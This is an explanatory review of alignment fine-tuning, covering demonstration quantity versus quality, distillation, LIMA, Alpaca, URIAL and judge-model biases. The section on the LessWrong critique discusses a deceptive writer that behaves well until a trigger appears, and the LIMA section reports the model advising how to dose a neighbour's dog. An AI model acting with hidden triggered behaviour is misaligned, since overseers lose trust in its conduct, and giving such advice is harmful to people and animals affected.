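# Data quantity versus demonstration quality in alignment fine-tuning, and distillation from stronger models

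## What are demonstrations, fine-tuning and distillation?

A large language model acquires its abilities in at least two stages. The first is pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has not been trained to answer questions or decline dangerous requests. The second is alignment fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further to behave helpfully, honestly and safely. The simplest way to do this is imitation. People or other models supply demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response worth copying, and training on them makes the model more likely to give similar responses.

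Researchers have disagreed since about 2023 about how many demonstrations fine-tuning takes and how good each one has to be. By then, some had assembled millions of examples, while others reported training good assistants on a thousand. Stronger models now generate most demonstrations, so the dispute also covers what a model picks up from the stronger model and whether that model's owner can forbid others to train on its outputs.

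OpenAI published some examples that make the gap between a base model and an assistant easy to see. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the base model GPT-3 a request, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story requests. That is a reasonable guess about the document, since writing prompts on the web often come in lists. InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI had built from the same base model, wrote the story. (The authors picked the prompts to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

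### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is the training method that turns demonstrations into behaviour. Call the prompt *x* and the demonstrated response *y*. The model assigns some probability to *y* given *x*, and SFT adjusts the model's weights to raise it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, as a sum over all demonstrations:

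loss = − Σ log p(*y* | *x*)

A language model produces one token at a time, so log p(*y* | *x*) is a sum with one term for each token of the response. Each term is the log of that token's probability given the prompt and the response tokens before it.

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the response "It is Dodoma." Suppose each word is one token, and the full stop and the marker that ends the response are also one token each. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

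| Response token | Probability before SFT | −log p | Probability after SFT | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Dodoma | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| end marker | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Loss | | 5.85 | | 0.98 |

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the whole response from about 0.003 to about 0.38. About nine tenths of the improvement comes from the first word and the end marker, as the model learns to answer in a sentence and then stop. The probability of the fact itself barely changes. The loss doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of gain, so a falling loss doesn't show whether a model has acquired knowledge or only a way of replying.

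The prompt's tokens usually contribute nothing to the loss. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, gave these tokens zero weight because this improved the results. The lowest loss on unseen demonstrations does not reliably indicate the best assistant. Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss began to rise after one pass through their data, but they trained for sixteen passes because human ratings of the model kept improving.

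SFT takes far less computation than pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining it. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for 24 hours.

Reinforcement learning from feedback often follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT version. At this stage the model learns from scores on its own responses instead of copying given answers. Contractors preferred the final model's response to the SFT model's on about 73% of prompts.

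### Where demonstrations come from

The most direct source of demonstrations is people. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The resulting SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. Volunteers can also do this work, though it still takes a lot of effort. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) describes 1,616 language tasks from 88 contributors, with each task reviewed by one or two other experts.

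A second source of demonstrations is existing text. A forum question and its best answer make a serviceable demonstration, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took three quarters of their small training set from such places, after filtering for votes, length and tone. Most web pages don't answer a question anyone has asked, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, generated instructions to match them. They fine-tuned a model on a few seed examples, had it write an instruction that each web document could answer, and then used the same model to pick out the best pairs. In both cases the responses are already written, and the work is in selecting them.

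The third source is a language model, which is much cheaper. Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six written by humans and two by GPT-3, and had it write more. A filter removed any instruction that overlapped too heavily with one already in the pool. GPT-3 also produced inputs and outputs for each new task. This yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for around $600, or less than a cent per example.

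One of the authors checked 200 of the instances by hand and judged only 58% of the outputs to be correct and acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the full set still made it far better at following instructions. Its score on a test of unseen tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. The authors' explanation is that even the faulty examples were mostly in the right format or partly right.

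### From task collections to Alpaca

Researchers built the first large instruction sets from existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering, adding a written instruction to each item. These sets grew quickly. A timeline in *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists 4.4 million examples in Google's Flan 2021, 12 million in the Public Pool of Prompts the same year, and 15 million in Flan 2022. Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of different tasks by fine-tuning models on anything from 8 to more than 1,800 of them. For all but the smallest model, accuracy on a benchmark outside the training tasks kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tasks. However, they warned against expecting the same gains from adding tasks without attention to diversity and quality.

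InstructGPT gave an early hint that more examples don't always produce a better model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from Flan 2021 and about a million from T0's training data, another collection of this type. These two models beat the model trained on 13,000 human demonstrations on only about 30% and 27% of prompts, respectively. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did many of the prompts in the human demonstrations. Flan and T0 consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what those customers wanted, so the result can't simply be credited to the care of the contractors who wrote the demonstrations.

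*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made this cheap method widely accessible. In March of that year, a Stanford group simplified the Self-Instruct procedure and replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions. Text-davinci-003 generated 52,000 demonstrations for under $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100. Five of the paper's authors then compared responses from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's response in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

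That near-tie impressed many people, but the five students were scoring answers to everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. The Alpaca team also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Its answers were short, like text-davinci-003's. The team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

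### Distillation

Alpaca is an example of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes how to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into one small enough to deploy. The student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. These probabilities contain information that a single correct label leaves out. In the paper's example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot.

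On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors. When it was also trained to match a larger network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. Alpaca's developers had only the text that text-davinci-003 generated, and training on such text is one of several forms of distillation from a language model.

### Two ways of judging the result

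Researchers who disagree about data have often measured different things. One measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. The other is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a human or AI judge prefers the model's response to a rival's.

In AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic version, the model under test and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions. A judge model reads each pair of responses and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, times 100. With three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate would be 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

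Win rates cover open-ended requests, which accuracy cannot, but response length can easily skew them. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. They then fitted a regression that estimates how much of each preference is due to the difference in length, and set that term to zero, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Older win rates without this correction deserve some suspicion, especially where one dataset has longer responses than the other.

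Factors other than length also affect a judge's scores. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a strong model's responses and had a judge model score them again. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%, whereas rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair because the sarcasm ran through the whole text and the error was in one place, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. They also compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. The rankings from two accuracy-based benchmarks correlated closely with each other (0.94) but much less with the ranking from a judge-based one (0.40 and 0.51).

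Newer judges still have this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five judge models almost always chose the response with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) over plain prose, one of them 97% of the time. Two human readers chose it much less often on the same 30 pairs, at most about 70% of the time even after allowing for the small sample. Biases also differ between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judge models and none in a fourth. A model's win rate can therefore change when the judge changes, as it can when the rival model changes.

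Accuracy is easy to compute and trust, but it only applies to questions with checkable answers, and about 57% of the requests in OpenAI's customer data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A dataset can therefore raise a model's win rate without changing its accuracy, or vice versa.

### Three meanings of "quality"

The word "quality" is also ambiguous, because researchers use it for at least three properties of a demonstration. The first is correctness. A response that gives Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma is wrong, however well it is written. The second is style, which includes tone, length, layout and consistency across responses. The third is how much information the response contains. "Dodoma" and "Dodoma, which replaced Dar es Salaam as the capital in 1974" are both correct, but the longer answer gives a model more to learn from, as does a solution that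 shows its steps.

These sometimes vary separately. The Self-Instruct data was poor in correctness but passable in format, and it worked rather well. More often they change together, which makes results hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs in their dataset, the model they trained on the new version did 10% better in human evaluation. The stronger model had presumably corrected errors, but it also wrote in a more polished style and may have explained more, so we cannot tell which of these changes the evaluators preferred.

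## Can a thousand examples turn a pretrained model into an assistant?

The idea that a small dataset could reshape a language model is older than ChatGPT. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, used 80 examples to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects. They were then at OpenAI, and they chose eight topics, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. On human attractiveness, for instance, they wanted it to oppose unhealthy standards and treat beauty as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as housing in San Francisco and ten on topics where the model had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the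 model's output was no better than her drafts.

The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). GPT-3's pretraining data was 570 gigabytes, nearly five million times as large.

Human raters scored answers to 40 test questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written each answer. The average rose from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Only six of the test questions resembled a training question. The gains were larger in larger models, and most scores on standard ability tests stayed within 1% of the original model's. Solaiman and Dennison guessed that the model was drawing on similar text from its pretraining data, an idea close to the hypothesis Meta's researchers later proposed.

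As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia. On an automatic measure of toxicity, these models scored between the original and the values-targeted ones. Because the control passages were ordinary prose and the 80 values-targeted examples were answers to questions, some of the difference may come simply from learning to answer questions. In small trials on the largest model, basic properties such as punctuation, answer length and whether the response addressed the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples.

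### LIMA's thousand examples

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues tried to build a general assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, and called the resulting model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". They wanted the prompts to be as varied as possible and the responses to all sound like the same helpful assistant.

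| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technical sites | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| The authors | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

Filtering was mostly automatic for Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. The team sampled across sites so that the biggest ones would not dominate, and took highly rated questions whose titles made sense on their own. They kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or mentioned other answers. They picked the Reddit examples by hand because jokes often get more votes there than informative posts do. For wikiHow, they used the article's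 title as the prompt and its body as the response.

The researchers wrote the other 200 responses themselves in a uniform tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. The whole set contained about 750,000 tokens. Judging by average lengths, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but more than half of the text the model learned to imitate.

Training ran for fifteen passes over the data. As with InstructGPT, the loss on unseen examples rose while the responses improved, so the team chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its responses to 50 spare prompts.

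The experiment was meant to test what Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only has to teach the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough. A good result from 1,000 examples fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, since a thousand examples could also teach a model something new. Later researchers have tested the claim more directly.

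### The comparison on 300 prompts

Crowd workers saw a prompt with one response from LIMA and one from another model, and chose the better response or marked neither as significantly better. A second group of authors had written 230 of the 300 prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. The other models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the April 2023 versions of Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, and the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations.

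A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists the wins and losses separately. The rest are ties, and the last column is the post's own estimate of LIMA's share once the ties are divided.

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | LIMA's share with ties divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
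| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The first row is the most informative, because both models started from the same LLaMA base and differed mainly in their demonstrations. People preferred LIMA, trained on 1,000 examples, about twice as often as Alpaca, trained on 52,000. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate quality from quantity, because LIMA's demonstrations were long while Alpaca's tended to be short, and readers may have liked longer answers.

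The LIMA paper also reports its authors' own grades for 50 of the model's responses. They judged half of them excellent and six to be failures. Most of those prompts had a training example in a related format, so they put together 20 that did not, such as a request for a stand-up routine. Of the responses to these 20, nine were excellent and four failed. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. The people who wrote the training prompts had also been in contact with those who wrote the test prompts, and the paper acknowledges that the two sets share some assumptions as a result.

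### Diversity, quality, quantity

To find out which property of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. They had ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test diversity, LIMA compared training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange did significantly better, though the paper acknowledges that the two sites differ in other ways too. To test quality, it compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and the filtered ones led to scores half a point higher. To test quantity, it repeatedly doubled the filtered Stack Exchange data, up to sixteen times the starting amount, and the scores stayed flat.

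The quality result is hard to interpret because the filter removed short answers and answers in the wrong voice, so it selected for length and style as well as for whatever the voters had rewarded. The grading instructions also reserved the top score for responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so a half-point difference could come largely from presentation. Every added example in the quantity test came from the same source, so the result shows only that more of the same kind of data stopped helping by this measure, which is a narrower claim than "less is more". Zhou and colleagues drew roughly that conclusion, attributing improvement to more varied prompts with good responses and not to quantity alone.

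Two small additions to the training set had a much larger effect. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns, and in six of ten test conversations LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Retraining it with 30 added dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. LIMA also often mishandled requests that specified a structure for the answer. After training with six added examples of such requests, it could write a marketing plan with the requested sections, although no training example was a marketing plan.

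These results are the paper's most persuasive evidence that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has, because 30 dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works. The results also show that a thousand examples leave gaps, and that someone has to notice each gap before filling it.

### Thirteen safety examples

Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree. Each was paired with a human-written response that refused all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

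LIMA did better when the harm was obvious, such as when it refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user complained that a neighbour's dog was waking the baby and asked what to slip into the dog's food, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Four unsafe responses in ten is a poor record for an assistant open to the public. Zhou and colleagues accepted that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could easily produce a weak response.

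### "Less is less"

The LessWrong critic thought the paper was misleading, and began with its headline figure. The abstract reports that LIMA's responses were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which combines 18% wins and 25% ties. Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equivalent or preferred to LIMA's in 82% of cases.

The post's 29% comes from a simple model of how people choose. In this model, a rater's preference for LIMA over GPT-4 varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve, and the rater declares a tie whenever the preference is close to zero in either direction. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons, so the upper edge of the tie zone is 0.92 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-4 won 57%, so the lower edge is 0.18 above the mean. Zero preference is midway between the edges, at 0.55, and about 29% of the curve lies above that point. Splitting the ties evenly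 gives 18 + 12.5 = 30.5%, and ignoring them gives 24%. By any of these measures, LIMA was clearly behind GPT-4 and Claude, somewhat behind Bard, and ahead of the two older rivals.

The author also objected that the paper had no benchmark results, so nobody could tell whether LIMA knew as much or reasoned as well as its competitors. Only LIMA was tested on the 30 sensitive prompts, so its 80% result could not be compared with other models' results. LIMA's developers had also written most of the test prompts, and people are bad at finding weaknesses in their own work. The author thought reinforcement learning from feedback exists mainly to make bad responses rare. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers on average but abuses the user one time in ten is worse overall, and a preference test on 300 ordinary prompts could miss this.

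One commenter defended the paper by arguing that human evaluation is generally better than benchmarks, which often contain errors or leak into training data. The same commenter said that GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so competing with it was a high bar. Another pointed out that some of the benchmarks the post's author wanted, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, measure ability, which alignment training was unlikely to improve. The author agreed, but maintained that running the sensitive prompts through the other models would have taken only a few hours.

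The post's last argument is more theoretical. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including dishonest and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on good examples makes the model favour writers who would have produced those examples. But a deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger appears would have produced the same examples, so no set of demonstrations can rule that writer out. A commenter replied that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. The post's author answered that the paper predicts a small set will tune a model "sufficiently" without defining the term, and allowed that it might mean safe responses 80% of the time.

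Another commenter attributed the disagreement to two meanings of "alignment". It can mean that a certain share of responses are good, or it can mean confidence that the model will behave safely on any input. If 99.7% of responses are good, a bad one turns up about every 300 questions, which is tolerable in a writing aid but alarming in a system where one failure could be catastrophic. LIMA's evidence concerns only the share of good responses. The argument about deceptive writers, however, applies to large datasets as well as small ones, because a million good demonstrations would leave the same possibility open. The author believed reinforcement learning could avoid the problem in theory, since it no longer trains the model purely to predict text. But reinforcement learning, too, scores the model only on the prompts it meets in training, so it is far from guaranteed to solve the problem.

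### Benchmarks and judges disagree

*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) added the benchmark tests that LIMA lacked. The team fine-tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML, either on LIMA's examples or on MosaicML's "Instruct" sets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples. The Instruct examples are mostly short, with many trivia-like questions, reading-comprehension exercises and mathematics problems. The team tested the fine-tuned models on 34 standard benchmarks, and separately had GPT-4 compare their responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

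Training on LIMA's examples improved both base models' benchmark scores, but the versions trained on Instruct scored higher. GPT-4, however, preferred the LIMA-trained models. On the benchmarks, a random 5,000 Instruct examples did as well as all 59,300 for the 7B model, and a random 1,000 did as well as all 56,200 for the 30B model.

| Training data | 7B: preferred to the LIMA-trained model | 30B: preferred to the LIMA-trained model |
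|---|---|---|
| Random Instruct subset (5,000 for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 40.9% | 20.5% |
| Full Instruct set | 45.3% | 39.3% |
| The same subset plus LIMA's 1,000 | 65.1% | 46.7% |

The mixtures, with 6,000 examples for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, also came close to the full Instruct sets on the benchmarks. Jha and colleagues concluded that composition matters more than size, and that a few thousand examples are enough if they include the kinds of task the model will be tested on.

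In the team's own results, however, the 30B model trained on the full Instruct set did nearly twice as well in GPT-4's comparisons as the one trained on a random subset, 39.3% against 20.5%, even though the two tied on benchmarks. So extra examples did improve open-ended answers when the data was poorly suited to them. GPT-4 is also known to favor longer responses when it acts as a judge. The LIMA-trained models wrote longer responses with more bullet points, and the team did not measure how much of the preference came from length. They also did not repeat any training run, so the smaller differences are in doubt.

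### Meta stops at 27,540

Meta's developers reached a similar view while building a real product. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how they started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too poor for dialogue, so they set aside millions of examples in favour of a smaller number from their own contractors. Their results "notably improved", though the paper gives no figures for the comparison. They stopped after 27,540 demonstrations. Data from different contracting companies varied noticeably in value, so the team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as the human-written ones.

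Once a model writes as well as its annotators, there is a practical reason to stop collecting demonstrations from them: more would add little, and the annotators' time is better spent choosing between the model's responses. Meta took this approach with *Llama 2*, collecting more than 1.4 million human comparisons for reinforcement learning, about 51 for every demonstration. *Llama 2* is therefore good evidence that supervised fine-tuning needs only tens of thousands of examples when a great deal of other training follows, but much weaker evidence about whether those examples would have been enough alone.

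### Seven examples of one person's style

The smallest datasets in this line of work have fewer than ten examples, but they serve a narrower purpose. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for making a model write like one particular person. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to overfit on so little data, so DITTO turns each demonstration into many comparisons.

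DITTO begins with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the person's examples. The model then writes several responses of its own to each prompt, and the method assumes that the person's version is better than all of them. Seven demonstrations with ten responses each give 70 comparisons. Training on these pairs raises the probability of the person's text and lowers that of the model's. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Responses from earlier rounds stay in the data and rank below later ones, which helps prevent overfitting:

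the person's text > current responses > earlier responses

Shaikh and colleagues took seven writing samples from each of 20 authors and had GPT-4 decide which of two texts sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods on average. They also asked 16 people, many of them doctoral students, to provide four example emails each and then judge new ones without knowing their origin. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of comparisons, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning (55.5%) and GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt (51.6%). Going from one demonstration to three improved the win rate by 11.9%, while going from one to seven improved it by only about 15.4%.

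DITTO started from a version of Mistral 7B that already followed instructions. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the same handful of examples, the resulting model won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO. They suspected that so few demonstrations can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to copy a style. This suggests that a handful of examples can adapt a model only if it has already been trained to follow instructions.

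### The size of current fine-tuning sets

Developers who publish their methods often use far more than a thousand examples. In a survey of open collections, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists 939,000 demonstrations for Tülu 3, a widely used general mixture, and more than 40 million samples for the post-training data that NVIDIA released with its Llama-Nemotron models. Even narrow models use large sets. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes fine-tuning three open models for security work on the 164,269 worked examples that remained after filtering.

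Other reports give dataset sizes in tokens, which makes them easier to compare with LIMA's 750,000. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of models for Portuguese, describes a mixture of about 874 million tokens, more than a thousand times as many. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 40 billion tokens, repeated three times. Before the repeats, that is roughly 50,000 times LIMA's total.

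Developers' reasons mostly concern what they want the model to do. LIMA had to answer questions and write short pieces. The fine-tuning data in *Motif 3* (2026) covers instruction following, reasoning, coding, knowledge and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Its developers keep the full history of each tool-using task so that the model learns from complete attempts, and one of these histories can be far longer than any forum answer. About three quarters of Laguna's tokens are agentic coding, and a large part of those are reasoning traces. NVIDIA's mixture also trains the model to switch its written reasoning on and off.

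*Motif 3* describes another way training data grows, similar to LIMA's 30 dialogues but on a larger scale. The developers trained a preliminary model, looked for the decisions that made it fail at agentic tasks, and, for each weakness they found, added related examples with corrected actions. They then discarded that model and trained a new one on all the data.

All of this is consistent with the plateau that Zhou and colleagues saw, which came from adding more answers of one kind. Today's developers are adding new kinds of examples, which is easier when models write them. They still filter, but unevenly. The Tucano developers kept only highly scored examples in most categories, but kept everything in general instruction following, which accounts for 80% of the tokens. Laguna's developers dropped mathematics problems that other models found too easy. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* also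 mentions a collection of 4 million model-written instructions that its makers filtered by quality and difficulty. The remaining 300,000, still 300 times as many examples as LIMA had, could match much larger mixtures.

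## Does fine-tuning teach anything new or only bring out what is already there?

The size of current fine-tuning sets doesn't refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the extra examples might teach new abilities or might only make existing ones easier to reach. The difference matters for safety as well as cost. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ability a model already has may take very little data or computing power to bring out, even if the model never shows it when simply asked.

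### Alignment by prompting alone

If the hypothesis is right that alignment only selects a format, a good prompt might achieve the same result without any training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first examined where an aligned model differs from its base model. They had Llama-2-7b-chat respond to 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the larger disagreements were over words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone or begin a refusal, and the two models agreed more as a response went on.

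These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. The base model was always given the chat model's preceding words, so it never had to begin or steer a response by itself. A single token can also decide whether an answer is right. Measures of internal similarity can mislead too. Chopra found that a small model's activations before and after fine-tuning had a similarity above 0.96 (1 would mean no change in direction), while the similarity of the finer features that make up those activations fell as low as 0.557.

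Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and gave it to base models. It contains general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. In one example, the assistant turns down a request for advice on torturing a friend and suggests better ways to handle the situation. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

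| Base model | With a bare template | With URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The URIAL prompt beat fine-tuning on the two stronger base models. For example, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not. URIAL doesn't change the weights, so everything in these responses came from pretraining or from the prompt. This is good evidence that the hypothesis holds for conversation, but Lin and colleagues accepted that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

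The result held up less well on MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores two successive replies out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with their official fine-tuned versions, and the fine-tuned version had the higher average every time. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the released GPT-4. On second replies the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. URIAL's examples each contain a single exchange, which partly explains the low second-reply scores. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the official version scored 7.73.

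Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues had generated text, which was to always take the most likely next token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Other settings made the base model perform much worse but hardly affected the fine-tuned one. So the base model could already follow many instructions, and part of what fine-tuning added was reliability across settings.

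The official models had also received far more training than a few examples could provide. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues took between 3 and 4,000 examples and used the same ones either in the prompt or for fine-tuning. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first replies, but fine-tuning was clearly better on second replies.

### Reasoning improves after the format has settled

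Conversation is the easiest case for the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tasks with checkable answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets ranging from 100 examples to several thousand. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (a benchmark called GSM8K), coding, following precise instructions, and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples along a power law:

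P = *a* × D^(1/*b*)

Here P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The curve therefore predicts these scores:

- 100 examples: 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66) ≈ 35.5%
- 1,000 examples: 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) ≈ 48.0%
- 7,500 examples: 19.47 × 7,500^(1/7.66) ≈ 62.4%

The model's measured accuracy with 1,000 examples was 46.5%, close to the prediction. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35 in mathematics, but by only 1.10 in coding, where *b* is 23.43. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the mathematics curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples.

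This curve gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The first 100 examples are enough to reach more than half of the final accuracy, but the next 7,400 add another 27 percentage points. To see what those later examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in each wrong answer. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

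So the later gains in mathematics did not come from layout, but they could still have come from using existing abilities more dependably. A model that can multiply may need training in when to do it. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with copies trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which responses were better, using the instructions from the LIMA paper.

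| Test | Measure | Trained on LIMA | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K | Preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
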